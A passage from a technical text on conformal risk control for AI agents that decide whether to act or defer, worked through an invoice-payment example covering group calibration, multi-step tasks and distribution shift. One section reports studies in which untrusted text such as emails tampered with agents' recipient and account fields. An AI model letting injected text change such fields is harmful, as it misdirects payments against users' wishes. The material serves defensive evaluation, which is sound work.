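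Each group needs its own calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that a class needs roughly 1/alpha calibration examples before its prediction sets become informative, and Vovk advises against letting the typical group fall below about 100 cases. For new suppliers, a joint error target of 1.5% in expectation would require 66 calibration cases before the agent could act at all. To certify a selective error rate of 1.5% with 95% confidence, the operator would need 199 payments to new suppliers without an error. If new suppliers receive 5% of payments, that means labelling almost 4,000 payments. Certifying both supplier groups at once, with the 5% failure probability split equally between them, would require 245 error-free payments per group, or 4,900 labelled payments in all.

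In the supplier table, though, more data wouldn't help the agent pay new suppliers. All 350 of their invoices have the same score and 20% of the payments are wrong, so the agent can meet the target only by deferring them all. Separate calibration keeps the overall average from masking a group's high error rate, but it can't rank the cases within that group.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree, with all cases at the top and narrower groups below. Each group has its own threshold, based on a Clopper-Pearson bound with the failure probability divided by the number of groups. The model answers a question if the question passes the threshold of its narrowest certified group. Otherwise, the method tries the wider groups above that one.

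They tested small language models on the ARC-Challenge science questions, with a target of at most 10% errors:

| Model | Method | Error rate | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One threshold | 7.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tree of thresholds | 1.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One threshold | 6.7% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tree of thresholds | 2.0% | 47.5% |

The tree lowers the action rate by 22 to 37 percentage points and leaves the error rate far below the target, so the models decline many questions they could have answered within the limit. For Qwen, the correction for several groups accounts for about 11 of the 37 points. Salem and colleagues attribute the rest to calibrating each wider group only on the questions the narrower ones left unanswered.

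Two features of this design would cause problems with the suppliers. First, the main experiments group questions into easy, medium and hard using the same confidence score that the threshold uses, so the groups can't separate two kinds of case that have the same score. Second, if new suppliers are too rare to certify, their invoices move up to the group of all remaining invoices, where a low average error rate can hide their errors again. The theorem covers the cases each group ends up handling, not all new suppliers. An operator who wants a guarantee about new suppliers should defer their invoices when that group fails its test.

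With five groups and an overall failure probability of 5%, each group needs at least 44 answered questions without an error to certify an error rate of at most 10%. A group of 30 cases, the smallest that Salem and colleagues keep, therefore can't pass even with no errors.

### Groups that overlap

An invoice can be from a new supplier, in a foreign currency and for an unusually large amount. Making a separate group for every combination soon leaves too few cases in each. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid this by describing the guarantee in terms of weights. For a function f that gives each input a weight of zero or more, they require that

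average of f(X) × miss ≤ alpha × average of f(X),

where "miss" is 1 if the prediction set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for new suppliers and 0 for everyone else, this says that the miss rate for new suppliers is at most alpha. Another f can be 1 for every foreign-currency invoice, including those from new suppliers. Other weights describe a changed mix of cases, such as three times as many new suppliers. A guarantee for every possible f would be a guarantee for every input, so the operator has to choose a limited family.

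The method gets this guarantee by using quantile regression to fit a threshold that varies with the input. Quantile regression fits a line with a chosen share of the points below it. At the best fit, that share is approximately right overall and for each feature in the regression. If the features are indicators for groups, the share is approximately right within each group. Gibbs and colleagues include the new case in the fit, which makes the guarantee valid for finite samples when the list of features is finite. For richer families of features, they estimate how far the result may be from the target.

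This approach has drawbacks that a single threshold doesn't. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the operator has to know in advance which shifts to allow for, that the method computes a new threshold for every case, and that its sets can be larger and so less useful. The method also still needs data from each group. If the family includes new suppliers, the method gives the same guarantee for them as separate calibration would, so it needs roughly 1/alpha of their invoices before it can do anything but defer.

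Multicalibration applies a similar idea to the confidence score itself. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in work on algorithmic fairness. A score is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, within every group, a fraction s of the cases scored s are right. The 98.5% score fails this test because only 80% of the payments to new suppliers were right. If nothing else distinguished the invoices, a multicalibrated score would be about 99.5% for known suppliers and 80% for new ones, and a threshold of 98.5% would then pass only the payments to known suppliers. With a multicalibrated score and a threshold of t, the earlier bound holds within each listed group, so the group's selective error rate is at most 1 − t.

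To build such a score, the developer finds a group and a score level where the score differs from the accuracy, corrects the scores there, and repeats until every remaining gap is small. The groups can overlap, but each combination of group and score level needs enough cases to measure its accuracy. Measuring an error rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point takes about 2,300 cases per combination. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that requires only that the average score in each group match the group's accuracy. It needs less data, but scores that satisfy it can still overstate a group's accuracy at the high levels where the agent acts.

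*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists weighted guarantees, fixed groups, and methods that fit a model of the distribution among the partial ways around the impossibility results. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, instead treat the local error rate as a function of the input and bound a measure of its size that penalizes high values more than an average does. The main version uses the L² norm, the square root of the average squared error rate.

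For the suppliers in the table, the average error rate is 1.5%, but the L² norm is 4.5% because squaring gives the 20% group much more weight. If an operator reduced the norm to 1.5%, at most 1% of cases could have a local error rate of 15% or more, whereas an average of 1.5% would allow up to 10% of cases to be that bad.

Lee and Ren's guarantee is exact for finite samples and needs no assumption about the form of the distribution. It avoids the impossibility theorem because "local" means an average over a neighbourhood, or another weighting the operator chooses, rather than a single input. The guarantee doesn't identify the bad neighbourhoods. It would suit an operator who can't list the risky groups in advance, but one who already suspects that new suppliers are risky would do better to calibrate them separately.

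### Rare fields in an agent's tool calls

The same dilution can happen inside one action. When an agent calls a tool, it fills in several arguments, or fields, which for a payment might be an account, an amount and a note. A wrong account usually does more harm than a wrong note. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, sort fields by role and study what happens to the rare, dangerous ones when a guarantee averages over all fields.

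They count an error when untrusted text, such as an email the agent has read, changed a field against the user's wishes and the system let the value through. The error rate for a role is the number of such fields divided by all fields with that role, including those the system stopped. It is therefore a joint error rate within the role. If a role makes up a share p of all fields and the average error rate is at most alpha, the error rate for that role can be as high as

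alpha / p.

Recipient and account fields made up about 12% of the fields in recorded runs of six language models. With a 1% limit on the average error rate across all fields, the rate in these fields could therefore reach about 8% if all the errors fell there. Their share ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the model, so the highest possible rate ranged from about 17% down to 5%. To guarantee 1% for recipients and accounts through the average alone, the operator would have to lower the overall limit to 0.12%. Barber and colleagues' crude method uses the same arithmetic.

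The measured error rates also showed this dilution. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, a threshold set to keep the average error rate within 10% let through errors in 10.5% of recipient and account fields. Calibrating a separate threshold for each role let through no errors in those fields. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the overall error rate under the same 10% limit was 2.9%, but every tampered recipient or account field got through.

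Rahman and colleagues apply conformal risk control to each role separately. The calibration sets had 145 to 531 recipient and account fields, depending on the model, which was enough to target an expected error rate of 1%. The observed error rates were between 0.0% and 0.3%. With single thresholds aimed at the same target, either the error rate exceeded the target for at least one model, by as much as 20 percentage points, or one model completed only 0.4% of its tasks. That comparison used a score with access to the text that defined the errors, which no deployed system would have. With a score that a deployed system could compute and a 2% target, separate calibration also kept the error rate at or below 0.3%.

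This protection reduced the number of tasks the models completed. With the realistic score and every flagged call rejected, they completed 9.9% of their tasks under separate calibration, 27.4% with a single threshold based on the average, and 35.1% with no checks. Separate calibration also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, compared with 16.4% for the single threshold. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so an agent that could try again after a rejection might complete more.

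The smallest calibration set had only 145 fields, too few to certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Even with no errors, the upper bound would be 2.0%. Rahman and colleagues also warn that several fields with the same role in one run may be correlated, which would make the binomial bound unreliable.

There were far too few credential fields, such as passwords and access keys, to meet even a 1% target in expectation. Each calibration split contained 0 to 22 of them, and even with 22, the strictest target conformal risk control can meet is 1/23, or 4.3%. Averaged over the splits, the strictest possible target ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Combining all six models gives only about 91 credential fields, which is enough to certify a bound of roughly 3% with 95% confidence, but a 1% bound would require about 300 fields.

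Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with recipients, accounts and commands, which gives them enough data for a 1% guarantee on the pooled group. They observed no credential errors, but they don't claim a separate guarantee for credentials, because the pool can meet its 1% limit even if the error rate for credentials is much higher. If credentials were 5% of the pooled fields, their error rate could be as high as 20%, provided the other fields had no errors. Until an operator has collected several hundred labelled credential fields, it is safer to have a person approve every action that uses a credential.

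## Extending the bound from one action to a whole task

The guarantees so far cover one action, such as paying one invoice. Most agents take many steps to finish a task. Before it pays, an agent may open an email, read the attachment, find the purchase order, compare the amounts and update a database. If one wrong step is enough to spoil the result, small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each fails independently 1% of the time. The chance that at least one fails is

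1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

To keep that chance to 5%, the operator can use the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. An error rate of 0.1% per step is low enough for 50 steps, because 50 × 0.1% = 5%. This holds no matter how the errors depend on each other.

| Steps | Chance of an error at 1% per step | Error rate per step for at most 5% | Error-free cases to certify that rate |
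|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.025% | 11,982 |

The last column applies the binomial test to one kind of step, with 95% confidence. If the 50 steps are all different and each needs its own certificate, the operator also has to split the 5% failure probability among them, which raises the requirement from 2,995 to 6,905 cases per step.

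### Errors that fall in the same runs

The union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two errors occur in the same run. With a 1% error rate per step, half of all 50-step runs would fail in that case. If the errors always occurred in the same runs, only 1% of runs would fail, but those runs would have an error at every step.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the exact failure rate of a two-step run as the sum of the two steps' error rates minus the chance that both steps fail. With 5% errors at each step, the run fails 10% of the time if the errors never coincide, 9.75% if they are independent, and 5% if they always coincide. With three or more steps, knowing how often each step fails and how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine the run's failure rate. Li constructs two cases in which each of three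 steps fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, but the run fails 73% of the time in one case and 96% in the other.

Li also measured this dependence in a pipeline that classifies network traffic and then names the type of attack. Across six language models and two datasets, the correlation between errors at the two steps ranged from about 0 to 0.78, apparently because some inputs were hard at both steps. Counting whole-run failures directly gave a bound 13.7% lower than the union bound when the audit sample was large enough, but a worse bound when the sample was smaller.

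Calibrated scores for each step don't solve the problem either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example with two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads. A score of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the scores gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the scores are still calibrated and the run never succeeds. In the survey's own tests on runs of up to 50 steps, the agent's stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

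### Recovery and checking

These calculations assume that an agent can't recover from a wrong step. But agents retry failed tool calls and sometimes notice that they have opened the wrong file. If the agent or a separate checker repairs nine errors in ten, the 1% error rate per step becomes 0.1%, and the failure rate for 50 independent steps falls from 39.5% to 4.9%.

That calculation depends on the checker catching the errors the agent makes. A checker built on the same model may misread the same invoice, so the operator has to measure how many errors remain after checking instead of multiplying the agent's error rate by the checker's.

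Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, use conformal prediction to locate the decisive error when a group of agents fails at a task. Their method returns an unbroken stretch of steps that contains this error with a stated probability, so the agents can go back to an earlier state and try again. The guarantee covers the location of the error but not the success of the second attempt.

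### Treating the whole run as one case

Steps within a run aren't exchangeable, so an operator with logs of 400 runs, each 50 steps long, can't treat them as 20,000 exchangeable examples for calibration. The agent has only the request at the first step, but by the fiftieth it has also seen the results of the previous 49. If it opens the wrong purchase order at step 3, all the later steps may use the wrong figures. The threshold also affects later steps, because whenever the agent defers, a person's answer becomes part of what it sees next.

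The main remedy is to treat each whole run as one case. Runs that start from separate requests can be exchangeable with each other even if the steps within each run depend on one another. The operator then has 400 cases instead of 20,000, but each one shows whether a whole run failed. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs fail, the operator needs 59 runs without a failure. In all 12 configurations of Li's experiments, auditing whole-run failures gave a tighter bound than combining separate audits of the two steps.

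### KnowNo: robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) calibrated over whole tasks for robots that plan with a language model. At each step of their method, KnowNo, the model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the conformal set contains every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose, and the person stops it if the right option is missing.

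To find the cut-off, Ren and colleagues collected 400 example tasks and labelled the right action at every step, which took about four hours. Each task's score is the lowest probability the model gave to any of its right actions. For example, a three-step task whose right actions got 80%, 35% and 60% scores 35%. Split conformal prediction on these scores gives one cut-off, which the robot uses at every step of a new task. The right action is in every set exactly when the task's score is at least the cut-off, so the guarantee for task scores also covers the whole task, without the union bound.

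The calibration tasks include only situations in which all earlier actions were right. A real run matches these situations until the first set that omits the right action, and the bound already counts that run as a failure.

The guarantee holds with 99% probability over calibration samples, so with 400 tasks, guaranteeing 75% success requires calibrating for about 80%. In the main multi-step test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been told. The target success rate was 75%. The baseline that asks for help adds options until their uncalibrated probabilities reach a set total.

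| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated sets | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo's 74% is 37 of 50 trials, which is within one trial of its target. But it needed a person's help in almost every trial. The chance of at least one request for help grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of an error does. A task with three independent steps, each with a 58% chance of a request, would include at least one request 93% of the time.

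The guarantee also covers all tasks together, including those in which a person chose the action, so it doesn't bound the failure rate among the 8% of trials that the robot finished alone. It assumes that the person always chooses correctly and that the robot can carry out the actions it plans, so it doesn't cover failures such as dropping an object.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests for help. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with a check on whether an action is feasible. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) describes IntroPlan, which produces tighter prediction sets, and S-ATLAS, which extends KnowNo to teams of robots. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small planner with a penalty whenever its prediction set contained a wrong option alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with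 a 95% target, this lowered the share of steps that needed help from 12.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 9.7%, and raised the share of missions completed without any help from 41.2% to 49.8%. With an 85% target, 92.2% of missions needed no help. At 96%, the extra training made almost no difference (38.3% against 37.8%).

### ToolChain-CRC: scoring a run of tool calls

KnowNo requires a list of options at each step. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, instead give each step a risk score from 0 to 1, which could come from a tool's error flag or a check on whether a retrieved document supports the answer. They combine the scores of a run with T steps into

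trajectory risk = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_T).

Three steps with risks of 2%, 30% and 5% give a trajectory risk of 34.8%. The system accepts the trajectory if its risk is at or below a cut-off. Otherwise it abstains, tries again or hands the case to a person.

This is the same multiplication that failed in the coin example, but here it is only used to rank the runs. Conformal risk control then sets the cut-off, treating each run as one case. Inaccurate scores don't break the bound, but they reduce how much the agent can do on its own, especially on long tasks. For example, fifty steps with a 1% risk each give a trajectory risk of 39.5%.

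Opoku and Banahene also prove that checking only the final answer can miss failures earlier in the run. They count a run as failed if any step failed, including a bad retrieval or a wrong tool output. The accepted failures therefore have two parts:

accepted failures = accepted runs with a visible error in the final answer + accepted runs with only an earlier failure.

Calibrating on the final answer bounds only errors in that answer. Suppose the system accepts a wrong final answer in 1% of all runs, and in another 6% it accepts a correct final answer even though an earlier step failed. A 1% bound on final-answer errors then holds, but the system accepts failures in 7% of runs.

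Whether the other 6% matter depends on the task. An agent that matches an invoice to the wrong purchase order might still pay the right amount, but it could also close an order that hasn't been delivered. However, the definition counts a run as failed even if the agent repaired its mistake, unless the audit excuses repaired steps.

The paper's most realistic test used an agent that retrieves passages from a public question-answering dataset and sometimes calls a counting tool. The target was 8%. The test tasks were harder than the calibration tasks, so the guarantee for exchangeable runs didn't apply.

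| What the calibration covered | Accepted failures, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
| Prompt and retrieval | 14.5% |
| Whole trajectory | 22.9% |
| Whole trajectory, adjusted for drift | 5.5% |

Calibrating the whole trajectory wasn't enough here without the adjustment for drift, but it was enough on its own in the paper's other comparisons. In a smaller question-answering test, for example, it reduced accepted failures from 12.2% to 1.0% while intervening slightly less often than the final-answer check.

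These are joint error rates, because the loss is zero whenever the system intervenes. In the test with the counting tool, the full method intervened on 86.4% of tasks and accepted the other 13.6%. Its joint error rate of 5.5% met the 8% target, but its selective error rate, the share of accepted runs that failed, was 5.5/13.6, or about 40%.

### Agents that choose when to stop

Some agents repeat a cycle of searching and drafting answers until they seem sure enough. Each extra check is another chance to stop on a wrong answer. If an operator allows 5% errors at each of three turns, the total error rate could reach 15%. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a single error budget across the turns. In the simplest version, limits of 1%, 1% and 3% add up to 5%. The paper's method, MiCP, also accounts for how many questions the model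 can't yet answer at each turn, and uses separate data to search for a good split.

At each turn, the model samples 15 answers and stops if they agree closely enough. It returns a set of answers, adding "Can't Answer" if it has used all its turns. This set is guaranteed, with the chosen probability, to contain the right answer if any sample was right, and "Can't Answer" if none was.

Zhou and colleagues tested three language models on five question-answering datasets, with at most three turns. Set coverage met the target in nearly all cases, and the average number of turns ranged from 1.8 to 3. But the sets held 2 to 43 answers on average, depending on the model and dataset. The method can therefore save searches but still leave the agent with more than one possible answer.

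*From Debate to Decision* applies conformal prediction to a group of agents. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds and state a probability for each option. The method, Conformal Social Choice, averages these probabilities and calibrates the average, so the individual models don't have to be calibrated. It acts only when the conformal set contains a single answer.

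Agreement between the models was a poor reason to act. They first disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (24%) they later all agreed on a wrong answer. Including questions they agreed on from the start, they were unanimously wrong 586 times and unanimously right 3,434 times, an error rate of 15%. With a 5% target, the conformal set held several answers in 82% of the wrong cases and 32% of the right ones. Escalating every case with several answers would leave about 106 wrong answers and 2,340 right ones, an error rate of about 4%. Simple cut-offs on the averaged probabilities caught almost as many of the wrong cases, 79% to 80%.

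The guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, not for stopping at the first round that produces a single answer. MiCP's budget addresses this problem. When the researchers tried stopping at the first single answer on law questions, about 6% of the questions ended before the last round, and 10% of those answers were wrong, even though the sets missed the right answer in only about 4% of all law questions.

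### Weighting errors by the harm they do

An error count gives the same weight to a misspelt note and a payment to a fraudster. The operator can instead use conformal risk control to bound the expected loss in money, if the loss has a known maximum. In the formula, the total money lost on the calibration cases replaces the number of errors, and the largest possible loss replaces the 1 added to that number. The result must stay within a budget per case.

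Suppose two agents each have 999 calibration invoices and make the same number of wrong payments at every threshold. Agent A can pay at most $1,000 per invoice and Agent B at most $5,000. The operator is choosing between three thresholds:

| Threshold | Wrong payments, each agent | A: money lost | A: bound per invoice | B: money lost | B: bound per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 15 | $7,900 | $8.90 | $22,000 | $27.00 |
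| 96% | 9 | $4,500 | $5.50 | $13,800 | $18.80 |
| 98% | 5 | $2,400 | $3.40 | $4,700 | $9.70 |

If the operator wants a joint error rate of at most 1%, both agents get a threshold of 96%. If the operator instead allows an expected loss of $10 per invoice, the threshold falls to 94% for Agent A and rises to 98% for Agent B.

Deferring after an irreversible action does not undo the harm, but ToolChain-CRC assigns no loss to a run once the system intervenes. If an agent sends money to the wrong account at step 10 and the system stops it at step 20, the run counts as harmless. An operator whose agent can take irreversible actions should count that loss anyway, and apply the threshold before each such action instead of at the end of the run. KnowNo already checks each action before the robot carries it out.

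Stopping halfway can also do harm, for example if the agent has cancelled an old contract but not yet signed the new one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that risk-coverage curves leave out this harm. It proposes estimating how much better the outcome would be if someone intervened now instead of letting the agent continue. This benefit can differ greatly between two runs with the same 5% chance of failure. If a failure would cost $20 to undo, a $6 review isn't worth it, since it saves $1 on average at best. If the agent is about to delete the only copy of a $10,000 dataset, the same review could save $500 on average. However, researchers haven't yet settled on a standard way to estimate this benefit.

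Rare, very large losses are the hardest to bound from data. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 leads to a wrong payment of $500,000. The expected loss is $50 per invoice, but a sample of 999 calibration invoices would include no such payment about 90% of the time. Conformal risk control would still account for the possibility, because it adds the largest possible loss divided by 1,000, or $500 per invoice, to the bound. With a budget of $10 per invoice, the agent couldn't pay any invoices.

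The operator would need about 150,000 error-free payments to certify, with 95% confidence, an expected loss of at most $10 using only the error rate and the largest possible loss. If the payment software refuses any payment above $5,000, the operator would need about 1,500.

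## Testing whether the bound holds when the inputs or the world change

The guarantees so far, for single actions and for whole tasks, assume that future cases resemble the calibration data. Take the agent that gave every payment a score of 98.5%. It was wrong on 0.5% of payments to known suppliers and 20% of payments to new ones. New suppliers received 5% of its payments, so its selective error rate was 1.5%. Suppose the company opens a branch abroad and the new suppliers' share rises to 20%. The selective error rate becomes

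0.80 × 0.53% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.4%.

The threshold and each group's error rate are the same as before, but the mix of suppliers has changed. The operator's upper bound of 1.8% was correct for the old mix, but it is now less than half the true rate. The operator can't detect the increase from the scores, which are all still 98.5%.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the same action on the same input is as likely to be right as before. The supplier example is a covariate shift. It invalidates a single bound over all payments, but separate bounds for each group still hold as long as only the sizes of the groups change. If the operator had certified an error rate of at most 1.5% for each supplier group, the error rate for any mix of the two would also be at most 1.5%. The operator can detect this kind of shift with unlabelled data, because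 counting new suppliers doesn't require knowing which payments were wrong.

In a label shift, some right answers become more common, but the cases with a given right answer look the same as before. Suppose 1% of invoices are fraudulent. The agent pays 15% of those and wrongly pays 0.9% of the honest ones for other reasons, so its joint error rate is about 1.0%. If a label shift raises fraud to 5% of invoices, the joint error rate rises to 1.6%. A bound on the share of fraudulent invoices that the agent pays would still hold.

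Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal a label shift too. If a filter flags 80% of fraudulent invoices and 1% of honest ones, it flags 1.8% of all invoices when 1% are fraudulent and about 5% when 5% are. An operator who sees the flags rise from 1.8% to 5% can infer the new fraud rate, but only by assuming that the filter still flags the same share of each kind of invoice. A new invoice template that makes the filter flag more honest invoices could cause the same rise without any extra fraud.

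In a concept shift, the right action for the same input changes. Suppose the company lowers the amount above which a manager must approve a payment from $10,000 to $5,000. The invoices and their scores look the same, but it is now an error for the agent to pay a $7,000 invoice without approval. If 3% of the agent's payments fall between the two limits and were all correct under the old rule, its selective error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. Unlabelled data can't reveal this, because the inputs haven't changed. To detect it, the operator has to hear about the new rule or check new payments. The only guarantee that still holds is that, at a fixed threshold, the joint error rate can't rise by more than the share of cases whose right action changed.

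Real shifts often combine these kinds. For example, images from another hospital system made cancer classifiers less accurate and worse at ranking their errors. The agent's decisions can also cause a shift.

### Weighted conformal prediction

If the operator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can reweight the old calibration data to match the new mix. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each case the weight

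w(x) = how common input x is in deployment / how common it was in the calibration data.

If new suppliers go from 5% to 20% of invoices, each of their invoices gets a weight of 20/5, or 4. Invoices from known suppliers get a weight of 80/95, or about 0.84.

Tibshirani and colleagues state their rule for prediction sets. For an agent that acts or defers, it becomes a weighted version of conformal risk control. For a new invoice x, the operator takes the lowest threshold at which

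(total weight of errors + w(x)) / (total weight of all calibration cases + w(x)) ≤ alpha,

where the errors are again the calibration cases on which the agent would have acted wrongly. If every weight is 1, this is the earlier formula, (errors + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the agent's scores now vary, the target is a joint error rate of 1%, and 50 of the 999 calibration invoices came from new suppliers. These are the agent's highest-scoring wrong proposals:

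| Score | Supplier | Errors so far | Weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | Known | 1 | 0.84 |
| 99.1% | New | 2 | 4.84 |
| 98.8% | New | 3 | 8.84 |
| 98.5% | Known | 4 | 9.68 |

Without weights, the rule allows nine errors, so the threshold would be below 98.5%. With weights, the total for all 999 invoices is still about 999, but each error on a new supplier uses up more of the allowance. For an invoice from a known supplier, the allowance is 1% of 1,000, minus 0.84, or 9.16. The top three errors fit within it, but adding the fourth would exceed it, so the threshold is just above 98.5%. For an invoice from a new supplier, the allowance is 1% of 1,003, minus 4, or 6.03. Only the top two errors fit, so the threshold is just above 98.8%.

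The joint error rate is then at most 1% on average over the new mix. This guarantee is again marginal, so the rate for new suppliers alone can be higher. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the same weighting works for label shift, with weights based on how common each right answer has become. The right answer for a new invoice is unknown, so to be safe, an agent's operator can use the largest weight the invoice could have.

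Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They aimed for 90% set coverage and created a covariate shift by resampling the test data. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Their method, which adds weighting, raised the average under the shift to 90.8%.

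Those weights were exact because the researchers had created the shift themselves. An operator usually has to estimate them, which requires unlabelled cases from deployment. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Estimated weights gave an average set coverage of 91.0%. Even with only five input variables, though, one of the two classifiers sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 99%. For an agent that reads whole documents, a classifier could often separate old inputs from new ones almost perfectly, and the weights would be useless.

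Infinite weights can also be correct. If the process that generates the calibration data never produces invoices in Polish, reweighting the data can't show how the agent handles those invoices.

### How much data the weights use up

Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on a few cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

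The effective sample size for the 999 invoices is about 678. If new suppliers had been only 1% of the calibration data, their weight would be 20 and the effective sample size would be around 215. In the wing experiment, the coverage of the prediction sets varied more between splits with weights than without. Coverage varied by almost the same amount under ordinary conformal prediction when the calibration set was cut down to the effective sample size.

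The rule of thumb for effective sample size can be too optimistic when a guarantee must hold with high probability. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with a group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of future cases. Each case in the group has a weight of 21, and every other case has a weight of 0.99. With 10,000 calibration cases, the rule of thumb gives an effective sample size of about 8,300. A bound based only on the largest weight would treat the data as about 480 cases (10,000/21).

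Pournaderi proves a bound that falls between these. For a 5% target, it divides the sample size by the average weight of the 5% of future cases with the largest weights, because the errors might be concentrated in those cases. Here that average is 5.2, which leaves about 1,900 cases. The most heavily weighted group makes up only 1% of future cases, so it can't account for all the errors a 5% target allows.

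These results concern set coverage, or the joint error rate for an agent. To certify the selective error rate, the operator can use a method by Park and colleagues that Pournaderi describes. It keeps each calibration case with probability w/B, where w is the case's weight and B is the largest weight, and discards the rest. The remaining cases have the same mix as future ones, so the ordinary binomial test works on them. In the supplier example, the operator would keep all 50 invoices from new suppliers and about 200 of the 949 others. Certifying a selective error rate of 1% would still require 299 error-free payments among the cases kept, so the operator would need roughly four times as many before discarding any. Because cases are discarded at random, two analysts with the same data can end up with different thresholds.

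### Allowing for any shift up to a stated size

An operator who can't estimate the weights may still be willing to assume an upper limit on them. If no kind of case becomes more than B times as common, the joint error rate at a fixed threshold can't become more than B times as high. Calibrating to a target of alpha/B therefore guarantees a joint error rate of at most alpha after the shift, whichever cases become more common. If B is 4 and the target is 1%, the operator calibrates for 0.25%. With 999 calibration invoices, conformal risk control then allows at most one error instead of nine.

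The same argument covers label and concept shifts if B limits how much more common any combination of input and right answer can become. This condition is hard to meet under a concept shift. If 0.5% of payments to known suppliers were wrong and a new rule makes all of them wrong, those errors have become 200 times as common.

The selective error rate can rise by more than a factor of B, because the action rate may fall while the joint error rate rises. In the main example, with a B of 4, the joint error rate could rise from 1.05% to 4.2%. If the action rate also fell from 70% to 35%, the selective error rate would be 12%.

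Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure the size of a shift differently and make no assumption about its kind. They use the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The operator chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, without looking at the data. Conformal prediction with these weights then satisfies

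loss of set coverage ≤ (sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the distance between the whole sequence of cases, including the new one, and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. If an agent acts only when its set holds one answer, the loss of coverage adds directly to the bound on the joint error rate.

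Suppose the distribution of invoices drifts by 0.01 percentage points with every invoice, so that the distribution behind the oldest of 999 calibration invoices differs from the current one by about 10 points. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of 10 points of set coverage. If each invoice instead gets 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the allowed loss falls to 2 points. But the total weight drops from 999 to 99, so the strictest joint error target at which the agent can act rises from 0.1% to about 1%. An extra 2 points may be acceptable when the target is 10%, but they would triple the allowed error from 1% to 3% when the target is 1%.

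The distances are usually unknown, so the operator has to assume how fast the data drift. Still, these weights have an advantage over the weights for covariate shift. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that if the data turn out to be exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weighting does not reduce set coverage. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that compares only the conformal scores, so new letterheads do not loosen it if the agent handles them as well as the old ones. On records of Australian electricity use, the set coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, but it stayed close to 90% when recent data were given more weight.

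### Promising a minimum action rate as well

All these methods can meet their error targets by deferring more cases, but an operator may also have promised that the agent will handle, say, 60% of cases alone. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study how much data it takes to certify both the error target and that share after a covariate shift. Their procedure returns either a certified threshold or a refusal.

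A minimum action rate makes certification harder because the operator can no longer retreat to the safest cases. Suppose the agent could act on up to 70% of the new cases before its selective error rate passed the limit. An operator who promises 60% has ten points of slack, and one who promises 65% has five. With less slack, the agent has to act on more of the risky cases, and its error rate gets closer to the limit. Liu and colleagues show that, up to constants, certification requires

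labelled calibration cases ≈ b/(k × s)², and unlabelled new cases ≈ b/s²,
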